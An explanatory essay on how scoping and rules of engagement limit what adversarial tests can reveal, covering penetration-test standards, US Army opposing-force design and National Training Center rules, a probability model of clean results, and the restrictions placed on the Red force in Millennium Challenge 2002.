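# How rules of engagement and scoping limit what adversarial testers can find

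## Scope, rules of engagement and what a clean result can show

In an adversarial test, somebody plays the attacker so that a system's owners learn about its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Armies send a mock enemy into the field against their own units, companies pay specialists to break into their networks, and AI developers have people or automated systems try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines red teaming broadly, as any activity that simulates an adversary's decisions or behaviour and uses the results to improve a defence.

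Testers never have a real attacker's freedom. Rules of engagement set which attacker they imitate, which machines they leave alone and when they stop. There are usually good reasons for these limits, such as keeping a test from shutting down a hospital's systems. But they also mean that a clean result, in which a test ends without finding the kind of flaw it looked for, has more than one possible explanation. The system may be sound, the testers may have looked in the right place and missed the flaw, or the flaw may be somewhere they had no permission to look.

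### The vocabulary

The red team (Red) plays the attacker, and the blue team (Blue) defends. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attacks on an organisation to improve that organisation's security. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, uses the term more broadly to include devil's advocates and boards of independent advisers. Limits on attack matter most for red teams that emulate adversaries, which the Board calls surrogate adversaries.

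One of the Board's examples is the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, which the US missile defence organisation set up in the early 1990s. Each round had about half a dozen young officers and civilian officials with recent engineering degrees and no classified information. They used commercial electronics and standard machine tools to design, and often build, devices meant to defeat American missile defences. Several of the devices worked well enough to go on real flight tests, though the Board could not tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence itself.

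That programme also had a clear threat model, a stated assumption about who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The assumed attacker had ordinary engineering skill, parts anyone could buy and no inside knowledge. The same agency ran another red team made up entirely of British citizens, who worked from unclassified American sources and any foreign sources but had no direct contact with the American side. That team represented a different attacker, so there is no reason to expect it to find the same weaknesses.

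An opposing force, or OPFOR, is a military unit that plays the enemy in an exercise, as one does at the U.S. Army's National Training Center. The Army defines it as a composite of the capabilities of real forces around the world, used in place of any specific enemy.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's computer systems. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes testers who mimic real attacks and usually look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. A bank might hire a firm, give it only a list of internet addresses, and ask whether it can reach the customer database from outside.

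The scope and the rules of engagement, written as two documents or two parts of one, then set the limits of the test. The scope is the set of systems, people, behaviours and harms that the testers may and should examine. The rules of engagement cover what testers may do, when, by which techniques, and who can stop them. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the PTES standard written by practising penetration testers, describes the difference as *what* versus *how*. For the bank, the scope might be "these hundred addresses, but not the mail server, which another company runs". The rules of engagement might be "scan only at night, do not open customers' records even if you can reach them, and ring this number if a server goes down".

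The distinction between scope and rules of engagement is less clear in practice. Scarfone and colleagues' template includes scope in the rules of engagement, along with the hours of testing, the permitted tools, the criteria for stopping and an "exclude list" of systems that testers must not touch. By their definition, the rules also give testers authority to carry out the listed activities without asking again each time. Without that authority, much of the testers' work would look like a crime.

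### What the test is for

Whether a limit does any damage depends on why somebody ordered the test.

Some tests exist to train the defenders. Scarfone and colleagues point out that when a company's technical staff know about a test, they can watch the testers at work and learn from them. The Army wants its opposing force to be a "challenging, uncooperative sparring partner", so the training has to be hard, but the force can be useful without knowing every kind of attack.

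Other tests are commissioned to satisfy a requirement, such as the card industry's security standard, which calls for penetration tests at firms that handle payment cards. The requirement then sets the scope, and a test that stays within it does what the customer paid for. PTES warns against making compliance the main goal, because "compliance does not equal security". It says the primary goal of a payment card test is to connect a breach of the card numbers to whatever the business most depends on, and that reaching the numbers is only the secondary goal.

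The remaining purpose is to discover unknown flaws. Limits on testing are a particular problem here, because nobody can say beforehand which exclusion will keep testers from finding one.

Suppose the rules forbid testers to phone the help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password, which is a form of social engineering (getting access by deceiving people). The ban hardly matters if the test is meant to give the network monitoring staff practice at spotting an intruder, and it doesn't matter at all if the test is meant to meet a requirement that covers only the card servers. But if the test is meant to find out how a stranger could get in, the ban leaves one way in untested. Unless the final report lists the exclusion, readers can't distinguish the result from one in which the testers tried the help desk and the staff refused them.

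Scarfone and colleagues suggest that the most realistic test is not necessarily the most thorough. In a covert test, senior management knows about the attack but the technical staff do not, and the testers want to show how much damage an intruder could do. They normally get in through the most basic weaknesses, move slowly to avoid notice, and often stop once they reach an agreed level of access, so many other flaws go unfound. The test gives a good picture of how alert the organisation is day to day, but not of how many weaknesses it has. NIST's publications differ somewhat on how much testing can promise. The glossary entry for *red team exercise* describes a "comprehensive assessment" of an organisation's security, while Scarfone and colleagues make the more modest and safer claim that testing does not give a comprehensive evaluation and often has a narrow scope.

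### Five kinds of limit

Choosing which enemy to play comes first, and it rules out attacks that only other enemies would try. A common error is mirror-imaging, which the University at Albany glossary describes as assuming that an adversary shares one's own worldview, goals and way of making decisions. The Defense Science Board lists it among the particular hazards for teams that play an adversary.

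The rules also limit which targets testers can attack and which techniques they can use. In a penetration test, the exclude list names the targets that are off limits, and the customer may also forbid certain tools or methods.

Time and access also limit what testers can find. Scarfone and colleagues name time as the main shortage that keeps tests narrow, while attackers "can take whatever time they need". Testers may have less access than a real attacker would, or more. The Board describes access as a "control variable" that the sponsor can increase or reduce. A long-running US Navy red team, which looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines, had access to the details of the submarine programme, and the Board considered this vital to its work. The young engineers building countermeasures were deliberately given no secrets.

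Those in charge can also intervene while a test is running. In a military exercise, the staff who run it, known as exercise control, judge the outcome of engagements and can overrule either side. The opposite arrangement is free play, in which Red chooses its own actions and is allowed to win. Intervention is milder in penetration tests, which have halting criteria and, in some covert tests, a trusted third party who makes sure the defenders check whether an attack is real before responding to it.

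The template from Scarfone and colleagues ends with signatures from the leader of the test team and the senior management of the organisation under test, so the organisation that a bad result would embarrass helps set the boundaries. The Board worried about a less visible problem, that a red team could lose its independence to the bureaucracy around it. It added that a team can also undermine its own independence by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants.

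### The arithmetic of a clean result

A little probability shows how much these limits matter. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw. Let *s* be the probability that such a flaw, if it exists, lies in scope, and *d* the probability that the testers find it if it does. Assume there is at most one such flaw and that the testers raise no false alarms. The probability that the flaw exists after a clean result is then

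$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-sd)}{p(1-sd) + 1 - p}$$

If *p* is 0.5, fifty of a hundred similar systems have a serious flaw. If *s* is 0.6, thirty of those flaws are in scope and twenty are not. If *d* is 0.8, the testers find twenty-four of the thirty and miss six. The six missed flaws and the twenty out of scope leave twenty-six flawed systems with a clean result. The fifty sound systems also get a clean result, so 26 of the 76 clean results, about 34%, belong to systems with a serious flaw.

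| Test | *s* | *d* | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 50% |
| One team | 0.6 | 0.8 | 34% |
| Two independent teams, same scope | 0.6 | 0.96 | 30% |
| Perfect testers, same scope | 0.6 | 1 | 29% |
| Everything in scope, ordinary testers | 1 | 0.8 | 17% |

Hiring a second, equally skilled team to test the same scope lowers the doubt from 34% to 30%. Even testers who never miss anything would lower it only to 29%, because twenty of the hundred systems have a flaw that no permitted test can reach. In general the floor is *p*(1−*s*)/(1−*ps*), which does not depend on *d*, so more effort inside a fixed scope cannot push the doubt below it. Sending the equally skilled second team to the part the first could not test would lower the doubt from 34% to 17%.

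Scope and skill play the same role in the formula, because only the product *sd* matters. If the testers are weak and the scope is already wide, hiring better testers helps more than widening the scope. In practice, testers can raise *d* themselves by working longer, though each extra day usually adds less, but *s* is normally agreed and signed before they start.

Limits on the assumed enemy and on the allowed targets and techniques mostly lower *s*. Short time and poor access lower *d*, although having no access to a component effectively narrows the scope. Intervention by those in charge can have an effect that the formula leaves out. If they set aside a successful attack, the result can be clean even though the testers found a flaw.

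These numbers are only illustrative, and *s* is the least reliable of them in practice, because knowing it would require knowing where the undiscovered flaws are. PTES suggests asking system administrators which of their systems are fragile, meaning prone to crash, old or unpatched. A cautious customer might well exclude those systems, which are plausible places for a serious flaw, so a scope that covers 95% of the machines could have an *s* much lower than 0.95. If two people read the same clean report and agree that *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.8, but one puts *s* at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the first should believe there is a 22% chance of a serious flaw and the second 43%.

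People who search for wrecks at sea use the same reasoning. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) divides the sea floor into cells, multiplies the probability that the wreck is in each cell by the probability that the search would detect it there, and adds up the products to get the probability that the search finds the wreck. A test with a fixed scope has two cells, in scope and out of scope, and only the first is searched, so the sum is *sd*. The formula above also includes *p* because the flaw, unlike the wreck, may not exist. A failed search raises the probability that the wreck lies where the searchers looked least. In the worked example, a flaw that exists has a 40% chance of lying out of scope before the test and about a 77% chance after a clean result.

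The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. For the 2010 search, oceanographic experts traced floating debris and bodies backwards along the estimated currents, discarded the paths they judged to be outliers, and drew a rectangle that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the wreck. Sonar teams searched it and found nothing. The 95% figure was probably much too high, although the search could have failed even if it was right. When Stone and colleagues ran their own backward drift of the bodies and allowed for uncertainty in the currents, the possible crash sites spread far beyond the 40-mile circle around the last known position. Their revised map took account of every earlier failed search, and in 2011 a new search found the wreck within a week, near the centre of the circle.

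A searcher can also make the other mistake, treating *d* as 1. In 2009 two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons on the flight recorders. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that, judging from the maps, they appear to have passed over the crash site and heard nothing. If the later searchers had ruled that area out because it had already been searched, they would not have found the aircraft.

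## Opposing forces built to resemble an expected enemy

During the Cold War, the US Army trained against a mock enemy that fought like the Soviet army. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) developed a replacement in the 1990s. TRADOC's *Light Opposing Force (OPFOR) Operational Art Handbook* (1994) was one of six pamphlets on a "capabilities-based" model, which was to become the basis for the opposing forces at the Army's combat training centres. Planners define a capabilities-based enemy by what it can do, such as lay mines or jam radios, without tying it to a country.

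The same idea underlies U.S. Army Regulation 350-2, *Operational Environment and Opposing Force Program* (2015). It defines an opposing force as a composite and requires the force to be "plausible" and "flexible". It also makes TRADOC's intelligence staff, the G-2, responsible for developing and approving opposing forces, so the people who study foreign armies also design the mock one.

### A composite of many armies

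To build the composite, the G-2's analysts reviewed how armies and armed groups around the world fight and picked out the tactics that worked best. Dunn (2020), a branch chief on that staff, describes the result as a model of the most dangerous adversary the United States could face in a tactical fight. The tactics went into the Training Circular (TC) 7-100 series of manuals. One of them, the U.S. Army's *Hybrid Threat Force Structure Organization Guide* (2015), comes with more than 10,000 pages of online directories that list the people, weapons and vehicles in enemy units down to the squad. A separate equipment guide sorts weapons into four tiers by quality, so trainers can give the enemy better or worse weapons without redesigning its units.

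The sample equipment list for a motorised infantry company of 181 soldiers includes Russian assault rifles, American heavy sniper rifles, Chinese grenade launchers and Franco-German anti-tank missiles. Probably no real company has ever carried this mix. The manuals call the company's fictitious country "the State", and exercise planners give it an invented name.

The Army argues for training against a composite enemy because experts disagree about which threats the country will face, and if it picked one, most of its units would probably end up fighting another. That is true, but no unit will fight the composite either, so the training helps only if what soldiers learn from it carries over to the enemy they do meet.

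Dunn adds that the G-2 wanted an opponent that could challenge an Army brigade in every task it might have to perform, and historically could not find one real force with the equipment, organisation and tactics to do that. A composite force can combine, for example, one army's tanks with another's ambush tactics to cover all the tasks.

The weak point is the selection of best practices. An army inferior on most measures may still use a tactic that no other army does, and analysts collecting the best tactics have little reason to include one they consider foolish. A brigade could then do well against the skilled enemy in training and be surprised by a cruder one in combat.

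### Four particular countries

For units that expect a particular opponent, the G-2 writes another set of manuals, the ATP 7-100 series (Army techniques publications), on Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Each covers one country's national strategy, its armed forces, the organisation of its ground forces, and the tactics those forces would probably use against Americans. The manuals are unclassified, but TRADOC also has classified studies of how Russia and China wage war, so trainers who use only the manuals presumably lack some of what the Army knows.

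Dunn recommends the country manuals for rehearsing a mission, or for any exercise that depends on knowing one enemy well. She considers them a poor fit for exercises that test general proficiency, because even the full range of one country's tactics may not challenge every American task. If a country has few aircraft, a faithful imitation of its army will give a brigade little practice at air defence. A brigade that trains against the Chinese model also learns nothing directly about the other three countries, or about armed groups that none of the four manuals describes.

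A model of one particular enemy can also be inaccurate. In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's forces there, said that "the enemy we're fighting is different from the enemy we war-gamed against". Wallace was talking about the games planners use to test a campaign plan, so his remark is not evidence that the opposing forces at the training centres had prepared his soldiers badly, although people often quote it as a verdict on military training.

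He then explained that the planners had known about Iraq's paramilitary forces but not how they would fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Whens?’ of War Blow Up a Storm*. He gave more detail that August in an interview reported by Kerr (2003) in *New commander discusses lessons learned in Iraq*. The planners had expected the Fedayeen, Saddam Hussein's paramilitaries, to stay in the towns and control the population. Instead, they came out and attacked, often suicidally.

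A composite built from best practices might well have left out suicidal attacks too. But Wallace credited his young soldiers and leaders with adjusting quickly, and they reached Baghdad in about 16 days. This somewhat supports the Army's case for broad training, since nobody had shown them this enemy beforehand.

By the early 2020s the Army was shifting from a capabilities-focused mock enemy back to a "threat-based" one, modelled on a named opponent. Ian Sullivan, the head of the G-2, told a 2024 conference on opposing forces that when he gave a briefing a couple of years earlier, the Army's chief of staff told him soldiers needed to know the Chinese army "like we knew the Soviets". Lieutenant General Milford Beagle accepted at the same conference that exercises have training objectives to meet, but said that soldiers should not be surprised by a Chinese brigade when they first meet one in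 combat.

Copying a particular enemy also requires its equipment, or something that behaves like it. The U.S. Army reported that working groups at the conference made ten recommendations for closing gaps in its opposing forces. They wanted better drones and electronic warfare, to reflect Russia's methods in Ukraine, and more anti-tank missiles for soldiers on foot. A G-2 analyst pointed to racing drones that fly at over 80 miles per hour. In 2018 the Army had already listed drones, modern anti-tank weapons and electronic warfare among the things an opposing force must have. Its specialists still counted them as gaps six years later, so a unit that did well in the years between had not necessarily faced them in realistic numbers or quality.

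The change was still incomplete in mid-2025. The recommendations, if senior leaders approved them, were meant to improve readiness by 2027. The National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures*, issued in June 2025, still refer to exercises set in the Decisive Action Training Environment, the Army's collection of invented countries. Their table of codes for the laser system that simulates gunfire includes the T-72 and T-90 tanks and many other Soviet and Russian weapons, but none with a Chinese name. The table is weak evidence about tactics, because an opposing force can imitate Chinese methods while its lasers send codes for Russian weapons.

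In practice, trainers seem to add the country model to the composite. Hunt's *Implementing Chinese Tactics in Training Events, part 1 Defense* compares the Chinese manual with the composite and suggests where exercise designers could add Chinese methods. This makes the enemy more specific while keeping a wide range of tasks in the exercise, but Chinese habits that depend on Chinese organisation or equipment may not carry over. Dunn recommends bringing in the whole training package for a country for its techniques to have their effect.

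### From Blue's tasks to Red's

What a unit meets in an exercise depends on the enemy's doctrine and on which parts of that enemy the planners include. To choose those parts, planners start with the American unit.

The U.S. Army sets out a ten-step procedure. First, the commander of the parent organisation decides which unit will train. Planners then set the conditions, which include the terrain, the weather and reasonable plans for both sides. Third, the commander selects the tasks to practise from the unit's list of mission-essential tasks, and can also draw on the Army Universal Task List.

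Planners work out what Red has to do only after they have chosen Blue's tasks. For each task, they choose a "countertask", an enemy action that makes the task difficult. Red needs to build barriers or lay mines if Blue wants to practise crossing obstacles, and it needs aircraft if Blue wants to practise air defence. A unit training for counterinsurgency should face insurgents, and one that has to practise chemical or nuclear defence needs an enemy with those weapons. When choosing countertasks, planners first consult the U.S. Army's separate list of tasks for opposing forces.

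In the later steps, planners turn these tasks into units. They decide what type and size of force could carry out the countertasks, find the closest match in the directories, remove what the training does not need and add what is missing. Somebody with authority over the mock enemy then has to approve the result. The mock enemy's strength must be realistic for the scenario, because the Army holds that skewing the balance in either direction "negates the value of training".

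This is a sensible way to use a short and expensive exercise, and it makes it likely that every task on the list will meet some resistance. It also means that weaknesses in unlisted tasks are found mostly by accident. Suppose a commander lists attacking and crossing obstacles but leaves out air defence. Planners then have no reason to include enemy aircraft, and the brigade may do well without anyone discovering that its crews have stopped watching for them. The exercise would look successful whether the commander omitted air defence because the brigade was already good at it or because nobody had thought about it for years.

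In the earlier formula, the task list does much to determine *s*, while a stronger opposing force raises only *d*.

The procedure still leaves some room for discovery. If the exercise reveals another task that the unit ought to practise, planners return to the fourth step and choose new countertasks. A countertask also specifies what Red must be able to do but leaves open much of how Red does it. A Red commander with mines can put them where Blue did not expect any, which can expose poor reconnaissance even if reconnaissance was not on the task list. Red is much less likely to discover a kind of attack that is missing from both the task lists and the directories, because it would have neither the orders nor the equipment to carry it out.

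### Rules at the National Training Center

The National Training Center, in California's Mojave Desert, has a permanent opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment. Visiting brigades fight it in exercises that last about two weeks. Lasers on weapons and sensors on soldiers and vehicles register most hits, and observers, who also coach the visitors, judge the rest. The headquarters that plays the visiting brigade's division also serves as exercise control.

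Secrecy explains the rules on signals-intelligence equipment, which intercepts and analyses enemy communications. Red's soldiers may not capture, shut down, search or tamper with it, or enter the areas around it that the crew has closed off with three strands of concertina wire. If they want one of the vehicles searched, a specialist observer with the right clearance has to do it. The equipment and the methods for using it can be classified as high as top secret, so the National Training Center probably needs some rule of this kind.

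An observer can still rule the equipment damaged, so the crew is not safe from attack. But the exercise cannot show whether the crew would destroy its equipment before the enemy reached it, or how the brigade would cope with an enemy who had captured a working set and learned what the Americans could hear.

Contractors play a support battalion that brings supplies forward from the rear. Under the rules, Red can attack their convoys, with an observer deciding the effects where necessary, but may not take the contractors prisoner. The center does not explain this exemption. Civilian safety is a likely reason, and so is cost, because the same people have to deliver supplies the next day. The brigade therefore gets no practice at replacing captured drivers or limiting what they could tell an enemy.

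The contractors normally run up to two convoys a day, one between 8 and 11 a.m. and one between 1 and 4 p.m., with extra convoys in an emergency. Shortages of trucks and staff probably explain the timetable, since convoys that go well forward need an observer as an escort. A brigade that relied on these deliveries could finish the exercise without discovering that it was bad at receiving supplies in the dark. The timetable can also create a weakness that would not exist in war, because a Red commander who knows it can time ambushes to match.

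The rules also restrict where both sides can go. All dry lakebeds and other environmentally sensitive ground are off limits, and tracked vehicles need clearance to enter some other areas. Everyone has to stay 200 metres away from fixed antennas. These are reasonable ways to protect the desert and expensive equipment, but they let a commander leave a flank unguarded if it is covered by a lakebed that a real enemy might drive across.

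The size of the training area also matters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2003 that a brigade at the center might have to manage supply lines of about 30 miles, while those in Iraq were nearly ten times as long. Wallace later said that the Army's supply systems had not met his expectations when large formations were moving. This relates more directly to the training centers than his remark about the war games, but it does not show that longer supply lines in training would have prevented the trouble.

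Several other rules could hide weaknesses in the same way. The center states the reason for some of them. For the others, the reason given below is the most likely one.

| Rule | Reason | Weakness it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners go to the division within 4 hours, or 12 with an extension | Training: Red needs its soldiers back | Inability to guard and feed prisoners for days |
| Observers may give important leaders a "second life" | Training | Confusion after a commander's death |
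| Vehicles may not manoeuvre within 50 metres of enemy soldiers on foot | Safety | Poor defence against vehicles at close range |
| A soldier attempting a silent kill must have an observer present | Safety and fair judging | Sentries who would miss an attacker who came alone |
| Observers credit non-standard weapons with half their maximum effective range | Probably the limits of the laser equipment | Exposure to improvised weapons at long range |

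Drones are also hard to score with the laser system. Both sides' aircraft are supposed to carry laser or tracking equipment, but aerial platforms are exempt when nobody has certified the equipment as safe to fly on them. Small drones are obvious candidates. When a drone is exempt, an observer presumably has to judge more of the hits it scores and takes, so the result depends on how dangerous the observer thinks drones are.

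The restrictions can change Blue's behaviour too. Every member of the visiting brigade is briefed on the procedures before training begins. A signals crew that knows Red isn't allowed to cross its wire has less reason to watch it. If the crew then ignores the wire, an observer can't easily tell whether the soldiers are careless or have understood the rules.

### A chance to train

People inside the Army have complained that its mock enemies were too constrained. In the early 2000s TRADOC was introducing a more adaptive composite enemy, described in the manuals that later became the TC 7-100 series. The U.S. Army's *Implementation of the Contemporary Operational Environment across the Training Domains*, an undated set of slides from this effort, lists complaints on a page headed "Real Issues". One is that the rules of engagement at the training centres constrained the opposing force to "give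 Blue a chance to train". Another is that some events did not follow the chief of staff's guidance to give both sides an "equal chance to win". The slides also include the question of whether the opposing force was a thinking enemy or an "inanimate training aid".

CMTC's *OPFOR Conference Outbrief*, a presentation from the Army's training centre at Hohenfels in Germany, repeats these complaints almost word for word. It appears to date from early 2002, because it describes an exercise in April and May of that year as upcoming. As a remedy, the trainers proposed that the rules respect an enemy that was "free thinking and adaptive" by allowing it to counterattack and operate continuously, and by imposing no time restrictions on it.

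The matching wording suggests that one presentation borrowed from the other, or that both borrowed from a third, so they are better treated as one complaint than as two independent ones. Neither presentation gives the number of exercises that had the problem or describes one of them. The trainers at Hohenfels were also asking for money to improve their opposing force, which gave them a reason to emphasize its limits. Still, the critics were objecting to their own institution's rules, which they knew firsthand.

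The obvious defence of returning simulated casualties to the exercise is that its purpose is training. If Red destroys a brigade on the first morning and nobody returns, several thousand soldiers have travelled to the desert to practise one defeat. Returning a "killed" commander to the exercise lets the staff practise the next battle. Under the Army's guide to the composite opposing force, trainers should tailor even an uncooperative opponent to the unit's training requirements.

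Reviving vehicles after a simulated kill can make an exercise more realistic. When a column drives into a minefield and the system scores many vehicles as killed at once, the senior observer may count only the leading ones as killed and revive those behind, because a real column would probably have stopped after the first explosions.

The reply is weaker when the Army uses the same exercises as evidence. Its guide also describes the mock enemy and its surroundings as a benchmark for measuring how effective training is, and for some of the work of developing new forces. Anyone using the results that way needs to know that the brigade won its third battle under a commander who had died in the first. If an observer records the first death before reversing it, the soldiers still get their training, and later readers can see what Red achieved and that the brigade needed help. The same dispute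 broke out in public later in 2002, over a much larger exercise called Millennium Challenge.

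## Limits imposed on the Red force during Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and was the largest joint experiment the American armed services had ever held. More than 13,500 people took part, some as live troops at nine sites and others at 17 computer-simulation sites. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says the experiment was meant to assess whether a headquarters in charge of all the services could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly.

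Two other new ideas supported the concept. Effects-based operations meant choosing each action, military or not, for its effect on the enemy. Operational net assessment was a database and a method of analysis that covered the enemy's politics, economy and society as well as its army. Its designers hoped it would let Blue predict the enemy's actions.

The scenario was set in 2007, and Red represented a rogue general in a Gulf country who had chemical weapons, ballistic missiles and several allied terrorist groups. The organisers wrote a personality for the general, whereas the Army's composite enemy has only a doctrine. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played him and led about 90 people. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell of the Army led Blue, which had 350 people.

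Van Riper had reason to want free play. In the previous year's exercise, the controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. Blue's commander never knew where they were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would have found them. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, recounts that Joint Forces Command then told Congress the exercise had supported effects-based operations. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, said publicly just before Millennium Challenge that Red "has the ability to win here".

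Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), dated 12 August, gives the most detailed account of what happened to that promise. It stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it to a journalist who had requested it in 2013. Five agencies reviewed the report before its release (National Security Archive, 2024).

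The report lists the restrictions on Red, usually gives the controllers' reason for them, and rates how much each would damage an assessment of the concepts. Van Riper calls his ratings subjective, and he had distrusted the concepts from the start. But he rates several problems as minor, including a simulated press that mostly took Blue's side, so he was not treating every inconvenience as proof that the exercise was rigged.

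### Limits in place before Red attacked

From the start, Red could not begin any significant attack between 21:00 and 09:00, though it could respond to Blue's actions. Exercise control explained that it had too few people to run Blue's side round the clock. Van Riper rated the damage as significant, but the rule is fairly easy to allow for because readers who know the hours can tell which results to leave out. The exercise gives little evidence about how Blue would cope with a night attack.

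Red could also launch its ballistic missiles only in two fixed windows, from 11:00 to 13:00 and starting again at 19:00, and only with advance notice, because the simulation was linked to real-world systems. On 27 July Blue destroyed twelve of the missiles between 11:01 and 11:14. If both sets of times use the same clock, Red probably fired as soon as a window opened, whereas a real enemy could have fired at any time.

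Another rule protected Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf. Red had planned to lay mines and to fire missiles at American ships from unidentified merchant vessels in the 17 days before the exercise began. The controllers did not allow this, because Blue had no way to revise its orders during that period. A carrier group, an amphibious group and advance parties from the Army and Air Force therefore started the exercise in the region, and the exercise could not test whether they would have arrived safely. The rule may also have hurt Blue, since its fleet began the war close to Red's missiles.

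The two sides also had to meet different standards for equipment. Red's staff had to give detailed evidence that each weapon could exist by 2007, while Blue had some weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until later, such as an airborne laser. Van Riper calculates that Blue fired 117 missiles in defence against ballistic missiles, 67 more than it could have had even if the first 50 of a suitable type had arrived a year early. He concludes that nobody should draw any conclusion from Blue's success at missile defence, though a reader can follow that advice and still use other results.

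### The attack on the fleet

Blue opened with an ultimatum whose last demand was surrender. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive war, so Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. He sent sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields used lights instead of radio to direct aircraft, which gave Blue little to intercept.

On 27 July Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed Blue's ships. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the carrier, and Jones reports the same losses in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, a Washington Post article published after the report's release. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack took "five, maybe ten minutes".

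The controllers decided that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them an amphibious ship or a major warship. Van Riper got his higher count from a retired naval officer who had 30 years' experience in surface ships and had commanded a group that trains sailors in damage control. According to the report, the controllers instead worked backward from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

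Kernan later argued that the simulation had made the fleet too easy to hit. In the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a September press briefing, he explained that the live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes, clear of commercial traffic. The simulation moved the virtual ships to match, which put them just offshore instead of over the horizon, where the Navy would normally fight. Red attacked at about that time. The organisers had also switched off some of the virtual ships' self-defence systems because those systems kept firing at civilian traffic.

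Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post very critical of Van Riper, argues that it would have been stupid not to reset the exercise under these circumstances. Its author also suspects that Red used the artificial starting positions to find the fleet. Van Riper's report describes filters that removed Blue's true positions from his workstations, so he couldn't have seen them there, but he might have guessed them from what he knew of naval training. The blogger admits that the accounts conflict and that the official report does not blame the simulation for the loss.

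The simulation did not let Blue's ships shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, a fault discovered after the attack. Van Riper's expert checked its effect by removing every hit from such missiles. Only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, came off the list of losses, so that fault alone did not sink the fleet. But the check did not account for the fleet's position or for what the disabled defences might have done against missiles from land and sea, which could matter much more.

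Blue would probably have lost fewer than nineteen ships in a real battle. But the attack also tested operational net assessment, and that result depends much less on how well the simulation handled missiles, since working missile defences would have saved ships without giving Blue's staff any more warning. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, told reporters at the same briefing that the assessment had obviously failed. He could see the strike coming, and Blue's commander sensed it, but Blue's staff "had absolutely no idea". Red had rehearsed the day before with about two thirds of the aircraft, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

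### Orders from exercise control

Kernan had the virtual ships refloated. On 29 July, two days after the attack, the Exercise Director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders for Red's forces to Red's chief of staff. The director explained that Blue had "not set conditions" for its invasion, so Red's forces had to change position for the exercise to continue and match the live events.

In messages included in Van Riper's report, controllers listed Red's anti-aircraft missile batteries and told Red to switch on the batteries' radars, which makes them easy to find, and to "absorb expected BLUE strikes". They planned to turn off any surviving batteries in the simulation before Blue's aircraft arrived. In another message, they asked for a corridor through Red's anti-ship missiles. Zenko writes that the controllers also forbade Red to fire on Blue's troop transports. Van Riper told his staff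 to obey the chief of staff, stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

The night rules also changed, and by 29 July the rule on land was that Red "will not initiate combat but Blue may". Van Riper thought the changes themselves did only minor damage, but he warned against using any results from the night hours.

Exercise officials gave three different reasons for not letting Red use chemical weapons. On 29 July Van Riper said that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The Exercise Director refused because this did not fit the character of the rogue general Van Riper was playing. Van Riper disagreed, since the character was clearly prepared to use chemical weapons against invading ground forces. When Red's chief of staff asked again on 1 August, the controllers said that Blue's response would have involved information classified above the exercise's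 level. In September Kernan told reporters that the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours and could not wait for the chemicals to clear. All three reasons may be true, but the last has nothing to do with how a rogue general would behave.

On 5 August, Blue was planning to attack four disputed islands but could not gather enough troops to outnumber the defenders comfortably. The controllers told Red to write a surrender for two of the islands. Van Riper thought Blue's difficulty could have three explanations: the designers had made Red too strong, operational net assessment had failed to direct Blue's forces to the right targets earlier, or the simulation had left Red with troops it should have lost. Only the second would have been a finding about the concepts being tested. The surrender let Blue proceed without anyone learning which explanation was right.

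| Restriction | When | Reason given | Van Riper's rating of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Red offensives from 21:00 to 09:00 | From the start | Too few staff to run Blue's side at night | Significant |
| Ballistic missiles only in fixed windows | From the start | Links to real-world systems | Significant |
| No attacks on Blue's deployment | Before the start | Blue could not revise its orders | Moderate |
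| No concealing who controlled Red's general | First two days | Too few civilian-agency staff on Blue's side | Significant |
| Only four ships counted as destroyed | After 27 July | Blue needed ships to continue | No single rating, but the two counts would lead to different assessments |
| Exercise Director gives Red's orders | From 29 July | Blue was not ready for the scheduled invasion | Very significant |
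| No chemical weapons | 29 July and 1 August | Out of character, then secrecy | Significant |
| Surrender of two islands | 5 August | To focus Blue's planning | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

Scripting also produced successes for Blue. Blue wanted to capture or kill Red's general but could not find him in the simulation. The controllers therefore gave Blue his location each day from 5 August until a raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

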